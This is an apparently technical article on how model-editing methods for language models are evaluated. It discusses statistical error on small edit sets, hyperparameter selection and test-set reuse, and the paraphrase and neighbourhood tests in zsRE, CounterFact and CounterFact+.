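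The degradation bound is one plausible reason $a$ could become large. With a high learning rate, the model learns the edits faster but reaches the permitted increase in loss sooner, so a search will probably favour a rate that keeps the edits in $T_1$ just within the limit. At that rate, a different set of twenty edits might exceed the limit one pass earlier, and training would have to stop with less learned. Testing on new sentences about the original twenty edits would not reveal this problem.

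### How much twenty careers can tell

The test sets contain hundreds of items, but some contain few edits. Gender Bias has only 20 edits in each pair, one for each career noun, such as "nurse". The table gives the sizes of both pairs and two illustrative standard errors for the test score, in percentage points. Both standard errors assume a success rate of 20% and items spread evenly over the edits.

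| Dataset | Edits (validation / test) | Evaluation items (validation / test) | Error if items are independent | Error if items on one edit correlate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 119 / 119 | 582 / 583 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Company | 86 / 86 | 421 / 403 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Gender Bias | 20 / 20 | 320 / 360 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Hard Syntax | 240 / 240 | 360 / 360 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Stereoset | 1,053 / 1,053 | 1,053 / 1,053 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
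| Temporal | 75 / 76 | 452 / 486 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

For Gender Bias, 20% is a realistic figure. The Backpack started at 9.2%, and sense fine-tuning under the strictest bound added 12.0 points. If the 360 items were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{360}} \approx 0.021,$$

or 2.1 points. But each career appears in 18 of the items, and a model that balances "she" and "he" after "nurse" in one sentence is more likely to do so in the next. With $m$ items per career and a correlation $\rho$ between them, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For $m = 18$ and $\rho = 0.3$ the factor is 6.1, and the standard error rises to 5.2 points. The 360 items then carry about as much information as 59 independent ones. (The value 0.3 is only an assumption, since the paper does not report the correlation.)

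Most of this error comes from the choice of careers. Under the same assumptions, drawing a different set of twenty careers contributes a standard error of 4.9 points, and drawing different sentences about them contributes 1.8. A developer who replaced only the sentences would miss almost nine tenths of the variance, so a new $E$ alone would be a weak check for a dataset like this.

Hewitt and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and report the standard error of the mean over those runs. This error indicates how much the result would change if one trained again on the same edits, but not how much it would change with other edits. Under the strictest bound, LoRA lowered the Backpack's success on Gender Bias by 0.8 points, with a reported error of 0.1. The drop is eight times its error, but it amounts to about three of the 360 test items.

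The gain of 12.0 points from sense fine-tuning is much more reliable. The model answers the same items before and after editing, so the effect of drawing an easy or hard set partly cancels. If editing never turns a success into a failure, the standard error of the gain is about 4 points with a correlation of 0.3. The gain is then almost three times its standard error, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 20 points.

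Country has many more edits but smaller differences between methods. At the strictest bound, sense fine-tuning leads full fine-tuning by three or four paragraphs out of 583.

### What picking the best of 25 adds

Suppose the researchers had used no validation pair and had picked the best of 25 configurations by score on the 360 test items. If all 25 were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the highest score would on average be 1.97 standard deviations, or about 4 points, too high. With ten configurations, it would be about 3 points too high. For comparison, the average gain from sense fine-tuning over all six datasets was 4.8 points at the strictest bound.

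But the assumption of independent errors is too pessimistic, because all 25 configurations use the same careers for training and the same items for scoring. If the items happen to be easy, every score rises without favoring any configuration. Selection inflates the winning score only through the part of the error that differs between configurations. If their errors correlate at 0.9, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - 0.9}$ and falls from 4.1 points to 1.3. With the larger error of 5.2 points, it falls from about 10 points to about 3. Real configurations also differ in quality, so luck affects the choice less.

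The common error remains in the score whichever configuration wins, though, and a held-out pair has a common error of its own. Choosing on one pair and reporting on another removes the upward bias but doesn't make the score more precise, which requires more edits.

To measure how much inflation their second pair avoided, Hewitt and colleagues would have needed to publish three scores for the winning settings: on $T_1$ with $E_1$, on $T_1$ with new test items in the style of $E_2$, and on $T_2$ with $E_2$. The drop from the first score to the second would show how much the settings had benefited from chance in the test items, and the drop from the second to the third would show how much they had benefited from chance in the edits.

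The Gender Bias results suggest indirectly that the validation scores were somewhat too high. Full fine-tuning and LoRA left the Backpack 0.1 to 0.9 points worse than before in five of the six combinations of method and bound. The search range includes learning rates so small that the model hardly changes, and 25 draws would almost certainly include one, so the winning configuration should have done at least as well as the unedited model on the validation pair. Its worse result on the test pair suggests a drop of up to a point from validation to test, which is small and could easily be noise in a few items.

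### What the two pairs have in common

A held-out pair can reveal overfitting only to features that differ between the pairs. Hewitt and colleagues call the pairs "entirely separate" but don't explain how they divided the countries, careers and other entities between them.

WinoBias, the dataset that supplied the career nouns, has 40 occupations, which is consistent with a split into two sets of 20 with no overlap. Country has 119 edits in each pair, or 238 in all, but the United Nations has 193 member states, so either the list includes many dependent territories or some countries appear in both pairs. Stereoset contains several stereotypes about the same group, so a random split by statement would put many groups in both pairs. A setting that suits statements about researchers could then score well both when it is chosen and when it is tested.

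The wording overlaps much more clearly. Each of the one-sentence datasets about capitals, chief executives, careers and stereotypes uses a single template for its edits, such as "The capital of [country] is". GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the Country and Company paragraphs for both pairs from the same instructions. The Gender Bias evaluation sentences may differ a little more, since each validation career has 16 and each test career has 18, but they come from one family of templates.

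If the test edits use the same template as the validation edits, testing on new entities will not show whether a developer has tuned a method to that template. Suppose a learning rate works well only when the edit ends with the answer directly after "is". It will do equally well on Mauritius in the validation pair and on the Comoros in the test pair, but it may fail for a user who writes "Port Louis is the capital of Mauritius", and neither score would show this. Detecting the problem would require a third pair, with edits in another form and paragraphs by another writer, preferably a human.

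The selected settings suggest that this matters more for some methods than for others. Across Company, Country, Gender Bias, Stereoset and Temporal, under the middle bound, the best learning rates differ by a factor of 680 for full fine-tuning, 22 for LoRA and four for sense fine-tuning. Some of the difference is chance, because full fine-tuning achieved so little on Stereoset that the choice of rate hardly mattered. The researchers also searched a narrower range for sense fine-tuning. Still, applying full fine-tuning's settings from one kind of edit to another would probably give poor results.

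Because it is measured on a held-out pair, a Country score is a fair estimate of how well editing works for a developer who already has 119 similar edits and 582 paragraphs to tune on, and who then makes 119 more edits. It is little evidence of how well editing would work for a user with a single wrong fact to correct, who has no validation pair and must take settings from somewhere else.

Some choices are also made before any search. Hewitt and colleagues chose a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions after comparing it with an alternative in early experiments. A held-out pair protects against such choices only if nobody looks at the test scores while making them.

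### When everyone reuses the same test set

The researchers published their code and datasets, so anyone developing a new method can use the test pair. If another group repeatedly tries ideas on $T_2$ and $E_2$ and keeps those that raise the score, it is using the test pair as a validation pair.

In theory, choosing settings on the same edits used for testing can greatly inflate the test score. Suppose 360 classifiers answer 360 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. If we score each classifier, reverse the answers of those that score below one half, and take a majority vote of all 360, the vote will be right on about 79% of these questions but only 50% of new ones. No single classifier is much better than chance, but each score reveals a little about the answers, and the vote combines that information.

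*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how ordinary statistical guarantees fail when an analyst's next question depends on earlier answers from the same held-out data. It proposed an intermediary that returns the training-set result when that agrees with the held-out result, and otherwise returns the held-out result with noise added. The analyst can safely make many more queries because each one reveals less about the held-out data.

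Reusing test sets has done less harm in practice than theory suggests it could, at least for image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, closely following the original collection methods. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and improvements on the old test sets corresponded to larger improvements on the new ones. If years of reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost most of their advantage. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

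This reassurance may apply less to model editing, where test sets can be much smaller. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 points, and a developer can gain little by choosing settings that scored well by chance. With a set of twenty careers, a developer can gain far more this way. The image results also show that a drop in scores on fresh data is hard to interpret. If someone rebuilt Country using a newer language model to write the paragraphs and every method scored lower, the reason might be that the new paragraphs give fewer hints. A change in the ranking of the methods would be better evidence of development overfitting than a fall in all their scores.

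### How two papers from 2026 choose their settings

Liu, Gao and Wu (2026) propose *MetaKE*, a locate-then-edit method that adjusts each fact's target vector according to how much of it the later weight change can produce. They test it on 2,000 randomly sampled edits at a time, a hundred times as many as in Gender Bias, and average over three random seeds. Their validation set is separate from the reported edits. They drew the extra neighbourhood prompts for one comparison from records outside the reported edits, the validation set and the final specificity prompts.

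They also use the same 15 refinement steps and step size for three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Shared settings carry less risk of overfitting to the development set than a separate search for each model would.

Their comparisons between versions of the method are less strict. In the comparison that removes one component at a time, the full method's scores match the main results for the same model and benchmark to the second decimal (96.84 for efficacy, 92.45 for generalisation and 33.12 for specificity), so it very likely used the same edits. This inflates the result if the researchers used the comparison to decide which components to keep, but not if they used it only to explain a finished method.

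Another comparison suggests that the researchers considered running time as well as scores. They tried four ways of protecting unrelated answers in GPT-J, with specificity ranging from 75.97 to 77.21. They adopted one that scored 76.76 because the highest-scoring one took 49% longer to run.

In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) edit a model that looks up stored vectors for short sequences of tokens, changing only those vectors. One setting is the number of extra wordings of each fact that the model generates for the edit. They compare zero, two, four, six and eight. The row for the default, four, is again identical to the main results, so they probably ran this sweep on the reported edits too.

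If they did choose the default this way, it could have raised their summary score by about a point at most, which cannot explain their lead over other methods. The score is the mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity. On CounterFact, the four settings with extra wordings score between 93.3 and 94.0, while the next-best method scores 81.1. On zsRE, a benchmark of questions and answers, they score between 75.2 and 76.4, while the next-best method scores 71.9. With 2,000 edits, luck is a minor concern. The bigger concern is that the settings may suit only the wording of these two benchmarks.

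Cai and colleagues also compute their errors in a way that would have helped with Gender Bias. They first average the scores of all prompts about one edit, then treat each edit as a single observation, and report

$$\bar{x} \pm 1.96\, \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of edits and $s$ the standard deviation of their averages. Several prompts about one fact then no longer count as independent evidence. For generalisation on CounterFact this gives $97.0 \pm 0.7$. For twenty careers, under the earlier assumptions, it would give about $20 \pm 10$. The interval leaves out the variation between training runs, which is the only kind that Hewitt and colleagues measured, and a careful report would include both.

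Searching for settings on separate edits can also make a comparison fairer to the baselines. Cai and colleagues list one setting for each of their baselines. One baseline, FT-L, is ordinary fine-tuning with a cap of 0.0001 on the change to any weight. It reached 15.3% efficacy on CounterFact, barely above the unedited model's 9.5%, while fine-tuning without the cap reached 94.9% but cut specificity from 86.8% to 43.8%. A looser cap might well have given a better compromise, and trying ten values on a validation pair would have shown whether it did. Hewitt and colleagues gave every method in a comparison the same number of random configurations, so a weak baseline in their results is less likely to result from a lack of tuning.

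## zsRE: testing an edit with rephrased questions

A simple way to find out whether an edit depends on its wording is to ask the edited model the same question in other words. New edits written in the old template can't show this. zsRE has been a standard dataset for testing edits with rephrased questions since 2021. Its name is short for "zero-shot relation extraction", the reading task it was originally built for. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) wanted a system to find facts in a text by answering questions about it, including questions about relations missing from its training data.

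The researchers paid crowd workers to write question templates for each relation. A worker saw four sentences with the entity's name replaced by "x" and the answer underlined, and wrote questions about x that the underlined words would answer. Other workers then tried to answer the questions, and the researchers discarded templates that usually failed. This left 1,192 templates for 120 relations. The templates for a person's occupation include "What did x do for a living?", "What is x's job?" and "What is the profession of x?".

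In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) turned the dataset into an editing test because people had written several wordings of the same question. They trained BART, which has 139 million parameters, to answer without the supporting text. The edit target is one of the model's lower-ranked answers, so it is plausible but often false. For example, an edit might make the model answer that the American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin was born in Addis Ababa.

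### Rephrasing by back-translation

Only 30% of the data had human paraphrases, so De Cao and colleagues generated more by back-translation. One model translates the English question into German, and another translates it back. This usually preserves the meaning but can change the wording. For example, "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?" could become "Auf welchem Kontinent liegt Mount Andrews?" and return as "In which continent is Mount Andrews located?". The German is only an illustration, but both English questions come from a record printed in Mitchell and colleagues' paper on MEND, which uses the same data.

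A rephrasing may change little of the original wording. In this record, it keeps five of the six words in the original question, in the same order. In another pair from the data, "Who is the Sun Public License named after?" becomes "The Sun Public License has been named for whom?", which changes the word order more but keeps the full name and the verb "named". By contrast, "What did x do for a living?" and "What is x's job?" share only "what" and the person's name.

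De Cao and colleagues also dropped any generated rephrasing to which the unedited model gave a different answer than to the original question. This removes mistranslations, but it also removes good rephrasings that the model answers differently, and an edit is probably most likely to fail on those.

### What near copies can reveal

An edited model can pass on a near copy of the original question by relying on the words the two share. For example, it will pass if it has learned to output "South America" whenever "continent" and "Mount Andrews" appear together.

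A method that only recognises similar questions can get a nearly perfect score on ordinary zsRE. Mitchell and colleagues built a simple cache that works much like GRACE, but its key is the average of the model's final-layer representations of the words in the edit question. With BART, the cache succeeded on over 99% of zsRE edits and their rephrasings, compared with 98% for MEND. On a harder version of zsRE, the cache fell to 32% and MEND to 66%.

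De Cao and colleagues found that the human paraphrases were easier than the others, even though the human ones differ more from the edit question. KnowledgeEditor in the table is their method, a network that learns to turn an edit's gradient into a weight change. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Edit question | Back-translated | Human-written | Other answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
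| Fine-tuning, first layer | 98.7 | 89.9 | 93.6 | 91.4 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 97.8 | 98.8 | 67.6 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 94.7 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 98.7 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained with rephrasings | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.5 | 98.6 |

The researchers suggest that some back-translations are clumsy or change the meaning. Another likely reason is that BART had already been trained on the human templates. Its training set had 244,173 questions, so if they drew on all 1,192 templates, each template appeared about 200 times on average. BART had therefore learned to give the same answer to "What is x's job?" and "What did x do for a living?" If so, neither set tests wordings that are both very different and new to the model.

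Rephrasings that are near copies of the original can still reveal edit overfitting in its narrow form. In a second task, De Cao and colleagues edited a model that judges whether claims are true. Fine-tuning its first layer changed the verdict on every edited claim but on only 42.2% of the back-translated versions.

Mitchell and colleagues' main score for MEND also hides some of these failures. Their "edit success" averages accuracy over the edit question and its rephrasings together:

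$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathbb{E}_{(x', y')}\, \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_y p_{\theta_e}(y \mid x') = y'\}.$$

Here $\theta_e$ denotes the edited weights, and $(x', y')$ is drawn from a set that includes the edit itself. With one rephrasing per edit, a score of 88% could mean 88% on both questions, or 100% on the edit question and 76% on the rephrasing.

### Learned editors practise on the same kind of rephrasing

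MEND's auxiliary networks train on rephrased questions. The test questions are new, but the same back-translation procedure produced the rephrasings for both training and testing. The networks may therefore learn which changes of wording that procedure tends to make, and one could not detect this from the held-out score.

Levy and colleagues had used a stricter split for their reading task, holding out one question template per relation so that the test included wordings that were not in the training data. The system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86.6% on familiar templates and 83.1% on unseen ones. The editing papers held out questions, but they did not reserve any way of rephrasing for the test.

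De Cao and colleagues found that training KnowledgeEditor with back-translations reduced its failures on back-translated questions by 35% and on human-written ones by 31%, so most of the benefit carried over. But when they let the editor repeat its update until the answer changed, the same training raised the back-translated score from 89.5% to 93.5% and the human-written score only from 96.8% to 97.1%. The human-written score had little room to improve, so this is at most a hint that the editor had adapted to the translator's style.

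This training also affects comparisons between methods. When Meng and colleagues compared ROME, which needs no training edits, with MEND and KnowledgeEditor on zsRE, they retrained both learned editors on zsRE's training questions, because the existing versions had been trained on Wikipedia passages. This was fair to the learned editors, but it means that only they had been trained on the dataset.

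### Why random questions are an easy test of specificity

In the Mount Andrews record, the random question that tests specificity asks which fictional work Dennis Rickman belongs to, and the answer is *EastEnders*. An edit would have to do very broad damage to change this answer. If the 120 relations were equally common, only one random question in 120 would be about the same relation as the edit, and fewer still would be about the same mountain.

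So neither half of the test catches a model that says "South America" whenever someone mentions Mount Andrews. The model passes the rephrased question, and a random question is very unlikely to mention the mountain.

The test is easier still because damage is usually measured by the drop in accuracy. BART answered only 22.1% of zsRE questions correctly before editing, and changing one wrong answer into another doesn't lower accuracy. De Cao and colleagues therefore also counted unchanged answers. They found that fine-tuning all of BART's layers changed about a third of its answers to other questions, although its accuracy fell by only 4.5% of the original value, or about one percentage point.

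Mitchell and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy when they tested MEND. On T5-XL, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, every editor they tested lost at most about 0.1 points, including KnowledgeEditor, which succeeded on only 3% of the edits. A small drop therefore couldn't show whether an edit was precise or had done almost nothing.

In one of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, a model edited to say that Andrés Manuel López Obrador is president of Mexico also named him as the vice president. In another, a model that had learned that Opel makes the Astra said that Opel also makes the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf, though it still gave the right makers for the Mustang and the Wrangler. MEND's training also uses random questions to teach specificity, so it seldom penalises such errors. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these questions are too easy, and that back-translation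 doesn't test whether a model can use the new fact to answer a different question.

### Harder questions inside and outside the edit's scope

Mitchell and colleagues addressed both problems a year later in the paper that introduced SERAC, a method that keeps edits in a memory outside the model. A classifier decides whether a new question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a second, smaller model answers using the edit; otherwise, the original model answers.

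The paper compares ordinary zsRE, which it calls QA, with a new version called QA-hard. QA-hard includes hard in-scope inputs, which are questions whose answers follow from the edit but differ from the edit target. If the edit says that Boris Johnson is the British prime minister, one such question is "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and another asks whether it is true or false that Theresa May holds the office. A model that just repeats "Boris Johnson" gets both wrong, so linking the subject to the target is not enough. Rule-based programs generated these questions, and some are ungrammatical.

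Hard negatives are questions that resemble the edited one but fall outside the edit's scope. For example, one edit concerns the class of the ship USS *Lawrence*, and its hard negative asks for the class of USS *Sumner*. To find such questions, the researchers ranked the other questions by the similarity of their sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) to that of the edited question, skipped the nearest 50 and sampled from the next 50. They skipped the nearest ones to avoid true rephrasings, but this probably also removed some of the best hard negatives.

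The table gives the results for T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, after ten edits made at once. ENN (Editable Neural Networks) trains a model in advance to be easy to edit. The last two columns count any changed answer, whether or not the old answer was right.

| Method | In-scope answers correct (%), QA | In-scope answers correct (%), QA-hard | Out-of-scope answers changed (%), QA | Out-of-scope answers changed (%), QA-hard |
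|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.2 | 32.1 | 5.4 | 10.9 |
| Lookup cache | 94.4 | 51.5 | 5.1 | 13.2 |
| ENN | 78.6 | 50.9 | 35.4 | 45.3 |
| MEND | 82.3 | 47.8 | 18.7 | 25.5 |
| SERAC | 98.6 | 91.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

The in-scope scores for QA-hard also include ordinary rephrasings. Multiplying the accuracies of SERAC's classifier and answering model gives an estimate that both were right on about 98% of the rephrasings and 84% of the hard questions. SERAC's overall score of 91.3% therefore implies that about half of the in-scope questions were hard. The cache could get about 47 points from the easy half alone, so only about 4 of its 51.5 points would come from hard questions. By the same estimate, MEND would get about 7 points from hard questions and ENN about 12. The cache, MEND and ENN therefore failed most of the hard questions, which is worse than their overall scores suggest.

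SERAC did much better, but its two parts had been trained on questions of the same kinds. With a classifier that needs more compute because it reads the edit and the new question together, it answered 98.3% of the in-scope questions correctly and changed only 0.9% of the out-of-scope answers. The paper that introduced QA-hard thus already included a trained system that almost solved it, but the result doesn't show how SERAC would handle entailed questions written by people. The edited models were also small even by the standards of 2022, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

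### How researchers still use zsRE

In 2026, researchers still use the older, easier design. Liu and colleagues, who tested MetaKE on zsRE, call the dataset "particularly suitable" for measuring robustness to paraphrase and whether other facts are preserved. That description seems too generous if the paraphrases are near copies of the original question and the questions about other facts are random.

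Descriptions of zsRE's paraphrases also differ. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) recommends the dataset for its human-written paraphrases, while *Editing Knowledge Representation of Language Model via Rephrased Prefix Prompts* (2024) describes them as back-translations. Both kinds exist, so a generalisation score on zsRE is hard to interpret unless the paper says which kind of paraphrase it used. Many researchers now use a ready-made version of the data. *O-Edit* (2024), for example, uses the one in EasyEdit, a software package for editing experiments.

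Recent papers often use zsRE to test editing methods on many edits in a row. In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) report such results for Llama-3-8B. Fine-tuning scored 30.5% for efficacy and 30.2% for generalisation, and MEMIT scored 34.6% and 31.3%. Most edits therefore failed even on their original wording. The two scores were close for both methods, particularly fine-tuning, so the rephrased questions revealed little that the original questions had not.

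## CounterFact: paraphrase prompts and neighbourhood prompts

The random questions in zsRE are rarely related to the edited fact, so they can't show whether an edit has spread to similar facts. Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact benchmark for their 2022 paper on ROME partly to detect this. It tests each edit on reworded prompts and on prompts about similar subjects, and papers from 2026 still use it.

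CounterFact's edits insert false facts. One record, for example, changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. When an edit inserts a true fact, the model may already give the right answer without it. GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) gave the target answer to 22.2% of the zsRE questions before any editing. Hardly any training text can have placed Gazi University in Glasgow, so if an edited model gives that answer, the edit is almost certainly the cause. False facts also make the test harder because their answers start out improbable, whereas earlier benchmarks often used answers that were already likely.

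The drawback is that CounterFact's edits differ from most real ones. A developer usually wants to replace an outdated answer with a true one, which the model's other knowledge may partly support. By contrast, an edit that places Gazi University outside Turkey conflicts with everything else the model has learned about it.

### How the records came about

Meng and colleagues started from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several hand-written prompt templates for each relation. They made each record in four steps:

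1. They took a fact and drew one template for its relation as the edit prompt, in this case "The headquarters of Gazi University is in".
2. They drew the false answer from the answers that ParaRel lists for the same relation, so a city replaces a city.
3. They drew two of the remaining templates as paraphrase prompts.
4. They searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects with the same relation and the same original answer. They put these subjects into the templates and drew ten neighbourhood prompts.

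The paraphrase prompts for this record are "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in" and "Gazi University is headquartered in". The first is almost a copy of the edit prompt. The neighbourhood prompts are about organisations that really are based in Ankara, such as the airline AnadoluJet, the Turkish Red Crescent and the football club Gençlerbirliği.

The shared answer is deliberate, because Meng and colleagues expected subjects with a property in common to have similar internal representations. When ROME gives one key a new value, it also shifts the values of similar keys. If the edit spreads, it is therefore more likely to affect the fact about AnadoluJet than a random fact about a soap opera.

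The full dataset has 21,919 records, which cover about 34 relations and 20,391 subjects. Each record has ten neighbourhood prompts, for a total of 219,190, but only 82,650 of these are distinct. Each distinct prompt therefore appears in between two and three records on average, so the effective sample is smaller than the total.

None of the ten neighbourhood prompts mentions Gazi University, so the record can't show whether a model outputs "Glasgow" whenever the university comes up. The later EVOKE benchmark includes questions that can. Meng and colleagues noticed a related problem in generated text, which they call essence drift. After one of their fine-tuning baselines edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model described the island as a university campus. The neighbourhood prompts could not have revealed this because they are all about other places.

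### One record through every score

Let $o^c$ be the original answer (Ankara), $o^*$ the new one (Glasgow), and $P(o \mid x)$ the probability that the edited model gives to answer $o$ after prompt $x$. Let $E$, $R$ and $N$ be the sets of edit prompts, paraphrase prompts and neighbourhood prompts. The efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores are

$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x \in E} \mathbb{1}\{P(o^* \mid x) > P(o^c \mid x)\},$$

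$$\mathrm{PS} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} \mathbb{1}\{P(o^* \mid x) > P(o^c \mid x)\},$$

$$\mathrm{NS} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathbb{1}\{P(o^c \mid x) > P(o^* \mid x)\}.$$

Each score has a "magnitude" version (EM, PM or NM) that replaces the yes-or-no comparison with the average difference between the two probabilities. The overall score $S$ is the harmonic mean of ES, PS and NS.

The probabilities in this table are invented.

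| Prompt | Glasgow | Ankara | Most probable word | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The headquarters of Gazi University is in | 2% | 1% | Istanbul, 60% | yes |
| The headquarter of Gazi University is located in | 3% | 2% | Istanbul, 55% | yes |
| Gazi University is headquartered in | 1% | 4% | Istanbul, 50% | no |
| Eight neighbourhood prompts, each | 1% | 5% | Istanbul, 40% | yes |
| Two neighbourhood prompts, each | 4% | 2% | Istanbul, 40% | no |

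The edit succeeds on its own prompt, so ES is 100%, and EM is $0.02 - 0.01 = 0.01$. One paraphrase in two passes, so PS is 50%, and PM is the average of 0.01 and −0.03, or −0.01. Eight neighbourhood prompts in ten pass, so NS is 80% and NM is $(8 \times 0.04 - 2 \times 0.02)/10 = 0.028$. The overall score is

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{50} + \frac{1}{80}} \approx 70.6.$$

This looks like a fairly good edit, even though the model would answer "Istanbul" to all thirteen prompts if it always output its most probable word. It would never place the university in Glasgow or give the right city for AnadoluJet. All three measures would be zero if they required the correct answer to be the most probable word.

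The magnitudes would expose this edit, since a margin of one percentage point is tiny. They also help in interpreting real results. In the 2022 experiments, GPT-2 XL edited with MEND passed 65.4% of paraphrase prompts, but the average margin across all paraphrases was only 12.2 points. If the paraphrases that failed kept the unedited model's average margin of −5 points, those that passed had an average margin of about 21. On many of them, the new answer was probably not the model's top prediction. For ROME, the average margin on paraphrases was 62.7 points. The main results tables in Lyu et al. and Cai et al. omit the magnitudes.

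Two further scores apply to longer text. The edited model continues prompts such as "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating", where the continuation should reflect the new fact although the prompt is not a direct question about it. The consistency score compares the words in these continuations with those in Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property, here organisations based in Glasgow. The fluency score measures the entropy of the two- and three-word sequences in the text. Text that only repeats the word "Glasgow" scores zero because all its sequences of a given length are identical.

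### The original ROME and fine-tuning scores

Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL, editing one fact at a time. All figures are percentages except the overall score.

| Method | Edit prompt (ES) | Paraphrases (PS) | Neighbourhood (NS) | Overall ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
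| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The first row gives the baseline for the others. Before editing, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer on 22.2% of the edit prompts and failed 21.9% of the neighbourhood prompts. ROME's neighbourhood score of 75.4% is therefore only 2.7 points below the baseline, and most of its failures come from what the model didn't know before the edit.

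The editing methods have similar efficacy scores but differ widely in their paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. Edits made by plain fine-tuning carried over to most paraphrases but also changed most of the neighbouring answers. Adding the cap protected the neighbouring answers but lost almost half of the paraphrases. Neighbourhood prompts also revealed damage that did not show up on zsRE. On zsRE, MEND left accuracy on unrelated questions at 24.1%, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model. On CounterFact, it cut the neighbourhood score from 78.1% to 37.9%.

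Meng and colleagues tested 2,000 records on GPT-J, where ROME scored 99.9% on efficacy, 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on neighbourhood prompts. Fine-tuning scored 100% on efficacy and 96.6% on paraphrases, but only 10.3% on neighbourhood prompts. The fine-tuned model also generated poor text. After an edit to make the musician Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, it wrote that his parents were from "Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt". The ROME-edited model wrote fluently, but its text had Knox's parents coming from Frankfurt and Knox himself born and raised in Hanover, which contradicts the edit.

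The fine-tuning baseline may be weaker than it needed to be. When tuning it on 50 random CounterFact records, the researchers varied only the layer and kept the learning rate at $5 \times 10^{-4}$. Hewitt and colleagues' searches showed that the best rate can vary widely between kinds of edit. The scores are now of historical interest in any case, since both models are old (GPT-2 XL dates from 2019).

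### Random text in training and in the test

ROME puts short pieces of random text before the edit prompt and looks for a change that works after all of them. This is meant to keep the change from depending on what comes before the subject's name. According to the paper's appendix, the model itself generates twenty of these pieces, ten of five tokens and ten of ten tokens.

Some of the test prompts, like ROME's training text, put a short, irrelevant passage before the subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, print a record that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. One of its paraphrase prompts is "Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies. Danielle Darrieux, a native", and the other starts with a sentence about an unreleased album. These passages are full sentences and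 somewhat longer than most of ROME's.

The Gazi University record has no such sentences, and Meng and colleagues do not mention them when they explain how they made the paraphrases. Two records are too few to show how common they are. Where they do occur, the paraphrase score measures both whether the edit survives a new wording and whether it survives unrelated text in front of the subject. ROME's edits are trained with unrelated text in that position, while the fine-tuning baselines were trained only on the bare prompt.

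Meng and colleagues tried ROME without the random text, and its overall score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1. If the whole loss came from paraphrases, with efficacy still at 100% and the neighbourhood score at 75.4%, then

$$\mathrm{PS} = \left(\frac{3}{86.1} - \frac{1}{100} - \frac{1}{75.4}\right)^{-1} \approx 86.4.$$

ROME's paraphrase score would have fallen by ten points, from 96.4% to 86.4%, slightly below the 87.9% of plain fine-tuning but still far above the 48.7% of capped fine-tuning. The random text may therefore explain ROME's lead over plain fine-tuning on paraphrases, though not its much better neighbourhood score. One could test this by giving fine-tuning the same random text, or by scoring all the methods on paraphrases without the extra sentences.

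### Putting the edited statement before the neighbourhood prompts

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suspected that the neighbourhood prompts were too easy because they never mention the edited subject. For an edit to the Louvre's location, for example, the prompts would be about other places in Paris. When they used ROME to move the Louvre to Rome in a small GPT-2 model, a mention of the Louvre led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such edits "loud facts".

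Their benchmark, CounterFact+, differs from CounterFact only in putting the edited statement before every neighbourhood prompt. A prompt from the Gazi University record would become "The headquarters of Gazi University is in Glasgow. AnadoluJet's headquarters are in", and the right answer is still Ankara. This is realistic, since an article that mentions one Turkish institution will often mention another.

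The researchers again applied one edit at a time. The table gives neighbourhood scores in percent.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, original prompts | GPT-2 XL, statement first | GPT-J, original prompts | GPT-J, statement first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| Capped fine-tuning | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |
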